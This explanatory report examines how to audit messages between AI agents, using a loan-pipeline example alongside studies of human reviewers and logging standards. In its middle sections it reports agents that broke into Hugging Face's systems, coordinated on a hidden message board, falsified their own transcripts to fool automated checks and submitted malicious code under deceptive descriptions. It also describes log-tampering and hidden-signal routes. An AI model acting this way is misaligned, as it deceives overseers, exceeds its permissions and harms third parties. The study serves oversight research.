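Wijk and colleagues started with only about 80 transcripts. OpenAI added around 200 more at their request, for a total of about 285. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems, the weaknesses the agents had exploited, or the board's location in the cache. Transcripts chosen this way can't be used to estimate how much relevant activity the search missed, though such a search is a natural way to begin.

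The investigators could check how much they were missing because the board and the transcripts were separate records. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to identify who wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those among the 285 transcripts. Their second draft warned that they might be missing most of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of them, and invited the investigators back.

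For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected because the agent had used the main board, regardless of what it did there. The investigators already had some of these transcripts. They sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They linked six more to an agent in the set but could not identify the writer of the remaining one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since a true share of about 95% could also produce 99 matches out of 100.

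The wider sample changed the investigators' account of events as well as their figures. Until the third visit, they had mistaken the coordinator's name for that of a project stage, so they did not know this agent existed. They later traced its assignments to 9 of 30 other agents. With only the first sample, they had also not discovered that agents had successfully falsified their own transcripts.

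Dana's lender would be taking a similar shortcut if it audited only loans that ended in default. That audit would include the income agent's overestimates but would miss good applicants who were rejected because the agent underestimated their income.

### Missing and falsified records

Even the wider set of transcripts had gaps, because machine restarts had wiped recent activity, some transcripts stopped too early, and a minority of the agents' communication took place on other channels. One agent found messages it had no memory of sending because a restart had erased the period when it wrote them. Allowing for such losses, the investigators believe their transcripts cover slightly more than 90% of the board's activity. They saw none of the board's messages from before the July replacement and had to take OpenAI's word that they were missing no critical steps from that period.

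At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries that misrepresented what an agent had run or the results it got back. Where agents explained why they wanted to tamper, they aimed to fool the imaginary automated check, not people. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise.

The true number is probably higher. An AI model searched every transcript for falsification but missed several cases that the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that had started the board. An earlier search for deception had missed the practice entirely. Subtler falsifications would also be harder to find. Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents had hidden large amounts of activity, some half-successful attempts should have turned up, and they found none. Their argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the search would have detected a half-successful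 attempt.

Many agents edited or deleted log files on their own machines, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a different mechanism. The board was more exposed than the transcripts because agents had gained administrator powers over the system that held it by 19 July, and OpenAI copied it only on 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board much, since every attempted deletion they saw had failed, but they can't rule it out.

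### Relying on AI readers

The investigators used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. The agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or evading security checks, and picked out passages for people to inspect. The work used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is around $300 per transcript, more than most lenders would pay to check a van loan.

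Wijk and colleagues call these readers "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, in which the most important findings were often hard to find, so the people supervising them had a second body of text too long to read in full.

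The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then asked a second reader on the same model to review the case, and it made the account worse by replying that the first reader might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was.

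GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Cotra says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the investigators don't believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm this. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Without AI readers, nearly all of the record would have gone unread. The investigators say that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors, but that people alone could not have done the job in the time available.

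Some of their findings therefore deserve more trust than others. The tracing of a random sample of messages to their writers is fairly solid, because someone can check the passage behind each match. The claim that 97 of 100 agents wanted information about scoring is weaker, because it depends on an AI reader's judgements of motives, which the investigators had no time to inspect closely.

### Limits of the investigation

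OpenAI also set the boundaries of the inquiry. The agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the assignment as covering only 7 to 13 July. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation, so the outsiders didn't examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June. The public mainly has OpenAI's account of that decision.

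OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed at most thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that nothing it removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment. They acknowledge considering whether the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and say this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and depended on the company for every dataset.

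### Why these cases give no rate

OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 20,000, about 6% used the main board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Neither percentage predicts what would happen in a loan pipeline, because most of the agents ran on an unusually persistent research model, many had impossible tasks, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test.

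The Sentry and shop cases don't show how often the problem occurred either. The engineer doesn't say how many analyses came out balanced, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the manager's approvals were unwise.

Cases reach the public only when someone notices them. These were noticed because the engineer had opinions about programming languages, an employee happened to know the law on onions, and Hugging Face was watching its own servers. Dana would receive an ordinary refusal, with no crash or break-in to prompt an investigation. Published cases may therefore omit most of the failures that are hard to notice, and a dramatic case can make conspicuous failures seem more common than they are. Researchers at OpenAI told the investigators that the models involved had been improvising message boards since at least May, and there are reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. So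 the behaviour was not a single accident, but its rate can't be calculated without also counting the runs in which nothing happened.

A lender could estimate its own rate of hidden failures by choosing finished applications at random and checking each one against the original documents. If it checked 300 and found none, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). This holds only if the people or programs doing the checking would recognise a failure.

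## Studies of whether human supervisors notice

The loan officer who signs Dana's refusal is supposed to catch the agents' mistakes, and laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on people in this role. No experiment appears to have tested whether people notice bad advice when they read messages between agents. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people review an AI system's recommendation, its finished work or a record of its steps, and the researchers know which results are wrong.

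### Finished work that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks and a coding agent to complete them. Each person received two correct programs, two with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two with a silent defect that the checks did not detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

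People fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did some checking beyond the compulsory checks, but in 23 tasks this extra checking was too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. One program, for example, ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. A more specific test, entering a charge and an equal refund, would have exposed the defect because the balance should then be zero. In 35 tasks people did produce evidence that exposed the defect, though in five of these they didn't realise what it meant.

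People fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them the first-round results. Seeing a program fail its checks may also have made people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people were in the group that saw a correct program in between, so this is weak evidence at most.

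Two-thirds of the programs in this study were defective. A loan officer who sees far fewer errors may be less alert, although one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Time pressure may matter too. Some of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed earlier said they checked less when rushed, but none of the reviewer experiments described here varied how much time people had. People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. This doesn't show that taking more time helped them notice defects, because repairing a defect also takes time.

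### Explanations and agreement

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people review AI advice better when they see more of the reasoning behind it. In the study, 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined recommendation. Some people also saw the two separate assessments, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

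The researchers chose the cars so that the combined recommendation was wrong a quarter of the time. People who saw only the combined recommendation rejected it in 43.8% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 35.4% for people who saw everything. The fuller display also raised acceptance of correct recommendations from 67.8% to 77.4%, so overall accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, still below the 75% that people would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

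People rejected wrong advice 41.9% of the time without the separate assessments and 35.8% of the time with them. Explanations made people accept more of the right advice but had no clear effect on how much wrong advice they rejected. The separate assessments changed decisions only when they agreed with each other. Mishra and colleagues had designed the experiment so that agreement did not indicate whether the combined recommendation was right. In most real systems agreement is slightly informative, so following it would be less of a mistake, though people may still overrate it.

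In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied agreement among separate AI advisers. They asked 348 crowd workers in Japan to make predictions from short profiles, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person answered alone, saw the predictions of one, three or five simple statistical models, and then answered again. Each model was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o turned the reasons for each model's prediction into a written explanation.

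The table gives the share of cases in which the 89 people who saw three models kept their own correct answer when most of the models were wrong.

| Prediction | All three models wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Whether a defendant would reoffend | 42% | 75% |
| Whether someone wanted a second date | 32% | 65% |

Tsuchiya and Baba didn't assign the disagreements at random, so the models may have split on different kinds of profile from those they agreed on, which could explain part of the gap. Still, the gap fits with what Asch found in people, although a lone dissenter did not reliably help language models. If dissent does help a loan officer, a summariser that reports only the majority view removes that help.

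Mishra and colleagues, by contrast, found that visible disagreement had no effect. The results may differ because their participants still had a combined recommendation to rely on, or because they hadn't committed to an answer beforehand.

### Reading the record of an agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing people on exchanges between agents. It reports three studies, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that browses the web for its user and displays its steps with summaries and screenshots.

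In one task of the first study, people asked the system how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the system couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three people noticed. The estimate was in the record, but the record was long and repetitive.

The researchers then tried shorter displays. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the steps leading to it looked reasonable. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the system's assumptions, although the tasks differed between displays.

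In the third study, the researchers built that list into the full record and compared this new display with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong, and the published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong ones with each display. People found errors faster with the new display, but they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary record). So if a lender gave its officers a tidier page and then asked whether they felt better informed, their answers could be misleading.

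### Approvals and interruptions at work

Many of these reviewers had no stake in the result, and people doing their own jobs may be more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Nine studies found it and four did not. The evidence was much weaker where experts did a task from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI system had suggested from company reports. Their attitudes to AI predicted their success better than demographic factors did.

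Data from products in daily use avoid the problem of artificial tasks, but they record only what people clicked, not whether they were right to click it. The most detailed public figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which long asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Yet they rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which are easier to form an opinion about than one more command in a long series.

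The approval rates cover only the requests that people still saw. Anthropic reported that 62% of users had at some point switched off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off.

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code usage, new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. After 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%, according to Blockchain News, and users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

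More frequent interruptions by experienced users could mean that they stop checking each action and watch for trouble instead. But someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing one, while someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt, so more interruptions don't prove closer attention. Anthropic's text, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also points out that manual approval was the default setting, so part of the change may just be users adjusting the product to their preferences. Users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it.

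In Dana's case, five agents finish their work before the officer sees anything. Surveys of practitioners could show how many steps agents take elsewhere before a person looks, but they have their own biases. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on interviews of 30 to 90 minutes with teams that run agents. The interviewers covered 11 topics in order of priority as time allowed, so some teams may not have reached the last ones. Teams that agree to be interviewed may supervise their agents better than teams that refuse, and they may describe the intended procedure rather than what staff do on a busy day. Even an exact number of steps would show only how often someone has a chance to look.

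### What a 97% approval rate can hide

Anthropic takes its 97% as a sign that many users click without reading. It may be right, but the rate alone can't show this. Suppose a share b of requests are bad. The reviewer rejects a share d of the bad requests and a share g of the good ones. Then

approval rate = 1 − bd − (1 − b)g

and very different situations give almost the same result:

| Situation | Bad requests (b) | Bad requests rejected (d) | Good requests rejected (g) | Approval rate |
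|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice, careful reviewer | 1% | 90% | 2% | 97.1% |
| Good advice, careless reviewer | 1% | 5% | 3% | 97.0% |
| Poor advice, careless reviewer | 20% | 5% | 2.5% | 97.0% |

Measuring how carefully people review requests requires planting some that are known to be bad and counting how many they reject. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, an outside firm had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automated filter blocked 89% of them.

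The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the people tested late may have differed from those tested early, since Anthropic doesn't say how the firm chose when to make the switch. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify making its filter the default. Real users probably reject more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, though nobody has published a figure for how much more.

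Dana's lender could run a fairer test on its own officers by slipping files with known errors into their normal queue and stopping these files before any decision takes effect. It would need to:

- **Include files known to be sound.** An officer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
- **Keep the planted errors rare.** If people become more careful after seeing a failure, frequent errors would raise the very catch rate that the lender is trying to measure.
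- **Vary what the officers can see.** Some should get only the recommender's page, and others should be able to open the bank statements and the fraud report as well.

The last of these matters most for a pipeline. If officers miss the false £2,000 when they have only the page but catch it when they can open the statements, they missed it because they couldn't have detected it from the page, not because they were careless. If they miss it even when they can open the statements, giving them more documents won't help.

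Planted errors test only whether the reviewer catches mistakes. To measure the quality of the agents' ordinary advice, the lender still needs to check finished files at random.

### More to read than people can read

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, so people have to supervise agents while they run. That would take far more of the reviewers' time. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, doubt that companies are ready for it. Even when software flags a problem, they argue, a person must decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or, for example, discriminatory, which takes knowledge of the field as well as skill in sorting alerts. They compare this work with computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and miss important ones,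 and 71% report burnout. Srikumar and Nguyen don't estimate the size of the reviewer shortage, so their case rests on this comparison.

If a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and properly checking each one against the documents takes 15 minutes, it needs 2,500 hours of checking a month, or about 16 full-time staff. That would be enough to check each finished file once, but not to read the messages between agents.

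The usual reply is that software can choose what people read, and Srikumar and Nguyen partly agree. They recommend watching high-stakes agents more closely than agents that summarise meetings, and they cite an Anthropic system that runs a check requiring little compute on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on what the first check flags. If a filter flagged 2% of the lender's applications, the officers would have 200 files to read, which would take 50 hours. Claude Code's automatic mode involves people even less. According to Anthropic, it hands control back to a person only after the filter has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

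A filter solves the problem of volume, but the person at the end can still be wrong:

P(error caught) = P(filter flags it) × P(reviewer rejects it once flagged)

If a filter flags 90% of errors and a reviewer recognises half of those, together they catch 45%. According to The Indian Express, METR describes a monitor that pauses suspicious actions for human review, and says one way it could fail is that the reviewer wrongly clears the action. Flags may make reviewers more attentive than they were in the experiments, or reviewers may learn to ignore flags after false alarms.

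The officers would also never see the errors that the filter missed, so the lender's random checks should include unflagged files. Otherwise the officers could not tell whether the filter had missed every false income figure or there were none to find.

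## What records of exchanges must contain, and what rules require

A lender can discover that Dana's income was wrong by checking finished files at random. To learn how the wrong figure reached the officer, and whether it decided the case, the lender also needs a record of what the agents told each other. Ordinary business software records that a step ran, when it ran and under whose account. TechTarget's *AI decision trails are the new audit trail* argues that this is not enough once software selects or summarises what people see. The record should then also show what evidence was available, what the summary left out and what the reviewer had on screen.

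### One entry in Dana's log

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) names five properties that make an agent auditable: investigators should be able to recover its actions, follow the whole run, check it against a policy, assign responsibility and trust the evidence. These properties mostly concern what agents did, but an auditor of advice also has to ask whether the advice made any difference.

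Suppose Dana earns £3,000 a month, but the income agent reported £2,000. The credit agent used the £2,000 figure and suggested a smaller loan. The table shows what the log might hold for one handoff, in which the summariser passed its page to the recommender.

| What the auditor asks | What the entry holds |
|---|---|
| Which case and step is this? | Application 4417, step 5, with the time |
| Who sent the advice, and with what authority? | Summariser, copy 12, model version 3.1; may summarise but not recommend |
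| Who received it? | Recommender, copy 7, model version 2.4; may recommend but not decide |
| What did the sender write? | "Income £2,000. Repayments £600. Three missed payments. Minor address discrepancy noted. A £12,000 loan would meet the rule." |
| What did the receiver read? | The lender's instructions, then the same page without its last sentence, which the program cut to fit a length limit |
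| Where did the claims come from? | Reports at steps 2, 3 and 4, with links to the bank statements and credit file |
| What would the receiver have done without the income figure? | Refuse in 12 of 20 separate runs |
| What did it do with the figure? | Refuse, and again in 16 of 20 repeat runs |
| Which options dropped out? | The £12,000 loan, in the length cut |
| What did the officer see? | "Refuse: repayments are 30% of income." The officer opened no other document. |
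| Has anyone changed this entry? | A code computed from this entry and the one before it |

The officer sees the case only later, so the program would add that row in a further entry linked to this one.

The log needs separate fields for the text sent and the text received because programs edit messages on the way. If it held only what the summariser wrote, an auditor would conclude that the recommender had read about the £12,000 loan and ignored it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a record format for such transfers and cites evidence that losses are common. In one test, programs that shorten an agent's history to save space kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. In another, which tested systems that merge an agent's stored notes, 48 of 49 combinations of system and model produced a merged note that kept a claim but dropped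 the limits its source had put on its use.

The rows on what the recommender would have done take the most computation to fill, because they require extra runs. Asking the recommender for its view before it reads the page would take less, but it could change the decision that the lender wants to record, because models may treat advice differently once they have committed to an answer. Separate runs avoid this problem, and the lender could do them for a sample of applications.

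The entry should state the adviser's authority, because the text alone doesn't show whether an agent overstepped it. For example, the recommender may send the message "Refuse", but the summariser would be overstepping its authority if it sent the same message. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each running copy of an agent a lasting identifier, so that investigators can tell apart the actions of otherwise identical agents.

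Agents often consider options and discard them, and a program can list those options only if an agent wrote them down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions.

The code in the last row is a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a text. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash. For step 5 the program computes

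h₅ = H(entry 5, h₄)

where H is the formula and h₄ is the hash from step 4. Someone who later edits step 4 changes h₄, and therefore every hash after it. If an auditor holds a copy of the latest hash, the edit will show. If nobody outside the lender holds one, the lender can edit the entry and recompute the whole chain.

### Files that agents share

A log of messages misses advice that agents pass through storage, as OpenAI's agents did when they used a package cache as a message board. Suppose one of the lender's fraud agents writes a mistaken flag against Dana's employer into the shared file on Monday, and another agent reads the file on Thursday while checking Dana. The log needs to include the write, to show who made the mistake and on what evidence, and the read, to show that the flag reached Dana's case. Because other agents may have changed the file in between, the log should also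 identify the version that the second agent read.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recommends recording where each important input came from, when it arrived and which agent used it. Shah and Kathrotia add that the company should keep any conversation that produced a stored note for as long as the note remains in memory. Otherwise the flag against Dana's employer could still be in memory after every record of its origin is gone.

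Nobody can list in advance every place where agents might leave each other notes. Logging the receiver's full input helps catch notes in unexpected places, because a text normally has to enter a model's input before it can influence the model. If an agent passed a message through the name of a cache folder, the name would appear in the input log even if nobody had logged the cache. The auditor would still need the storage system's records to find out who created the folder.

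### Who writes the log

A log can have every field in the table and still be false. An agent's harness, the program that runs it and calls tools on its behalf, usually writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 software frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. A language model made these judgements by reading the code. A second model, from another company, agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave the other framework partial credit.

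A hash chain can show whether a log has changed since the harness wrote it, but not whether the log was accurate to begin with. Dai and colleagues modified a coding agent called aider so that it left one of the model's replies out of its log in 14 runs, and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain verified all 28 logs.

Logs also lose material without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked tool calls or replies for reasons like this, but those logs still looked complete.

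Careful reading did not reliably reveal altered logs. The researchers made one change to each of 115 logs and mixed the altered versions with the originals. One AI reader recognised 49% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another recognised 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. At least two of three human readers recognised 37% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals.

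A second log, written outside the harness, worked far better. The test environment recorded both the exchanges between the harness and the model and the harness's actions on the computer, and software then compared the two logs. On runs for which the researchers had fixed the rules beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) calls this recording method boundary interception, as opposed to logging code built into the agent's software.

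Each alteration in the experiment was small and affected only one of the two logs. A lender that controls both logs could falsify both, so it would be better for the model's supplier to keep the second one. In these runs, the supplier's stored copies of the calls matched the outside log exactly. But a supplier sees only what goes into and out of its own model, so if the summariser and recommender use different suppliers, neither supplier has the whole exchange.

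Human approvals have the same weakness, because agents sometimes work through people's accounts. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup by the person who directed its coding agents, reports that the available records could not establish whether agents had submitted any of the engineers' 259 approvals. If Dana's recommender can sign in as the loan officer, an entry reading "approved by officer" is weak evidence that a person looked. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends that anyone who makes a claim about an agent first name the records that would settle it and who writes them.

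### What protocols and frameworks record

Google's Agent-to-Agent Protocol supplies some of the fields in Dana's entry. According to *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), it has standard forms for messages, tasks, results, changes in a task's status, and an agent's advertised identity and skills. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) found no tamper-evident log, no way to preserve a minority view and no rule for referring a decision to a person in version 1.0.1. One official extension adds identifiers that link the steps of a task, but it doesn't define a record that would let anyone replay the decision. Developers can write their own extensions, so a lender could add the missing fields, but its partners' agents would have to support them too.

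Much therefore depends on what each developer decides to log. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a sample log entry for the protocol that includes the calling agent, the receiving agent, their permissions, the time taken and the outcome, but has no field for the message. In Dana's case, such an entry would show that the summariser called the recommender and that the task was "completed".

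OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how software runs, has conventions for AI systems. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include the agent's identifier and version (where available), the model's name and the number of tokens. The messages given to the model are marked "Opt-In", so a lender that keeps the default settings would record the length of the summariser's page but not its text. OpenTelemetry's older *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* cites privacy and data volume as reasons to let companies turn text capture off. The conventions are unfinished, and *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) gives their overall status as "Development".

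Shah and Kathrotia compared traces based on these conventions with their own format in 240 simulated runs. Half of the runs contained a planted fault, such as a constraint lost in a summary or an approval that an agent used twice. The OpenTelemetry traces exposed 23.3% of the faults and produced false alarms on 35% of the normal runs. The new format exposed 98.3% with no false alarms. Without the fields that link each output to its sources, the share of faulty runs in which the researchers could identify the faulty step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

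Shah and Kathrotia designed both the format and the faults, so the near-perfect score can't be used to predict what an auditor would find in a working pipeline. The low score for the ordinary traces is more informative. Many of the faults left no sign in those traces, so even careful reading could not have found them.

Popular agent frameworks do little by default to show who authorised an agent's work. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) ran a test scenario in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of the three has a built-in record of how authority passes from one agent to another. LangGraph can pause and wait for a person, but *Right to History* (2026) notes that the pause leaves no verifiable history. These findings apply to a lender that uses the frameworks unmodified, since developers can add such records themselves.

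Tracing an action to the person who authorised it becomes harder as work passes through more agents. *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that no protocol can prove which person authorised an action at the third or fourth handoff. A draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, similarly says that systems may record the software component that acted but not the person who authorised it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems, though the figure may not be representative.

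*HDP* (2026) proposes a signed token that carries a person's authorisation and gains a signed entry with each handoff between agents. In Dana's case, the token could prove that the officer had authorised the credit check. It would not show an auditor whether the credit agent had given good advice, so the lender would also need the messages.

### What the law and official guidance require

Neither the EU's AI Act nor Australia's criteria for agentic AI expressly requires an organisation to keep the messages its agents send each other. The Act comes closer, because Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, as quoted in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk under the Act, so a lender in the EU with a pipeline like Dana's would have to comply.

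Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, which doesn't necessarily mean showing them the agents' messages. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on organisations that use the systems. Six months may be enough for an applicant who challenges a refusal, but a borrower who should never have received a loan may take two years to default. Financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

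The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The logging requirement was delayed in 2026 and takes effect in December 2027 for standalone systems and in August 2028 for systems embedded in other products, according to PromptQL's *How to Build an Audit Trail for AI-Generated Answers*.

Whether Article 12 covers agents' messages depends on what counts as an event. A lender could log only the application's arrival, the recommender's output and the officer's signature, and claim to have recorded events automatically. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reads the article more strictly, arguing that a log of a chain of actions must show how one step led to another, and that the trails produced by LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen do not meet this standard. It also objects to relying on an agent's own account, because agents have reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

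*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) raises a practical difficulty with the stricter reading. When several agents share a decision, no single log contains all of it. If the broker runs the income agent, Dana's lender receives the £2,000 figure but not the agent's instructions or the statements it read. The Singapore Consensus would make whoever operates the orchestration responsible for keeping the trail coherent across organisations, but it doesn't give the lender a right to the broker's files.

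Australia's criteria apply to government agencies, not private lenders. In an addendum to its AI technical standard, the Australian Government says agencies must continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment. This monitoring "may include" interactions between agents. Agencies "should" also set up a central control system, which may include audit trails. An agency could therefore monitor its agents' messages as they are sent without storing any of them.

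Non-binding guidance is more specific. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends logging message handoffs and intermediate outputs, and notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging of the execution chain. A lender could write the same requirement into its contract with the broker without waiting for a regulator.

### What a complete text log leaves out

Even a log of every word would omit some of what influenced the agents, because a model may have reasons it never writes down. For example, models that followed one of two conflicting instructions almost never mentioned the conflict. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that investigators cannot in general reconstruct an agent's reasoning from saved states of the program, and proposes recording the reasoning as the agent works. Such a record would give auditors more to read, but it would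 still be the agent's own account of its reasoning.

A replacement test can reveal an influence that the text doesn't mention, but only if the log records the exact input, model version and settings. According to PromptQL, a company can promise an identical rerun only with a downloadable model, no random choice of words and fixed supporting software. With other systems, the auditor has to compare rates across repeated runs. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the auditor can't run the test.

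The server that runs a model often stores the numerical results of processing earlier text in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to repeat the work. If a program deletes part of a conversation but the server keeps the cache, the deleted text can still affect the next answer. In a test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, cached results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request did not contain the deleted words. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in sessions that stay open after the program abandons a step, and they recommend logging which cache the model used.

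Agents could also pass such numbers to each other instead of writing messages. A log could store the numbers, and an auditor might use them to repeat the run, but nobody could read them as they would the summariser's page. Agents might also agree on a signal hidden in ordinary text. The log would then contain every word but not what the words meant to the receiver.

### Storage and privacy

Srikumar and Nguyen warn that logging every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents would impose impractical costs on a bank, though they give no figure. For a lender of modest size, storage alone looks affordable. Shah and Kathrotia's entries average 524 bytes because they hold identifiers, labels and hashes, and point to the full text elsewhere. If each application involves 50 transfers, 10,000 applications a month produce about 260 megabytes of entries. Adding 20 kilobytes of text for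 each transfer brings the total to roughly 10 gigabytes a month, and ten years of that would fit on an ordinary disk.

Records take more storage when agents work for hours or look at screens. A million runs a day with a thousand transfers each would produce about half a terabyte of entries daily, not counting any text. Screenshots can take up gigabytes per thousand transfers, and a program can't capture them again if the page has changed. OpenAI's investigators found that searching and reviewing such records costs more than storing them.

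Companies can cut these costs by recording less. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where companies may log one packet in a thousand. The lender could use a sample like that to estimate how often its summariser loses warnings, but the sample would be useless to Dana unless it included her application. Discarding records by length is risky too. *Soei* (2026), which studied 45 sessions with coding agents, found that a limit on stored history dropped the long sessions that held half of the evidence.

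Fuller logs also expose more about the people in them. *Soei* reports that raw agent logs routinely contain credentials such as passwords, and recommends removing these before storage. Dana's log would hold her bank statements and perhaps the reason she was in hospital. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that an exhaustive trace can collect more data about workers and users than a dispute requires. Such a trace can still be unintelligible to users or unavailable to the person affected, so even a complete log would help Dana little if she could not make the lender show it to her.

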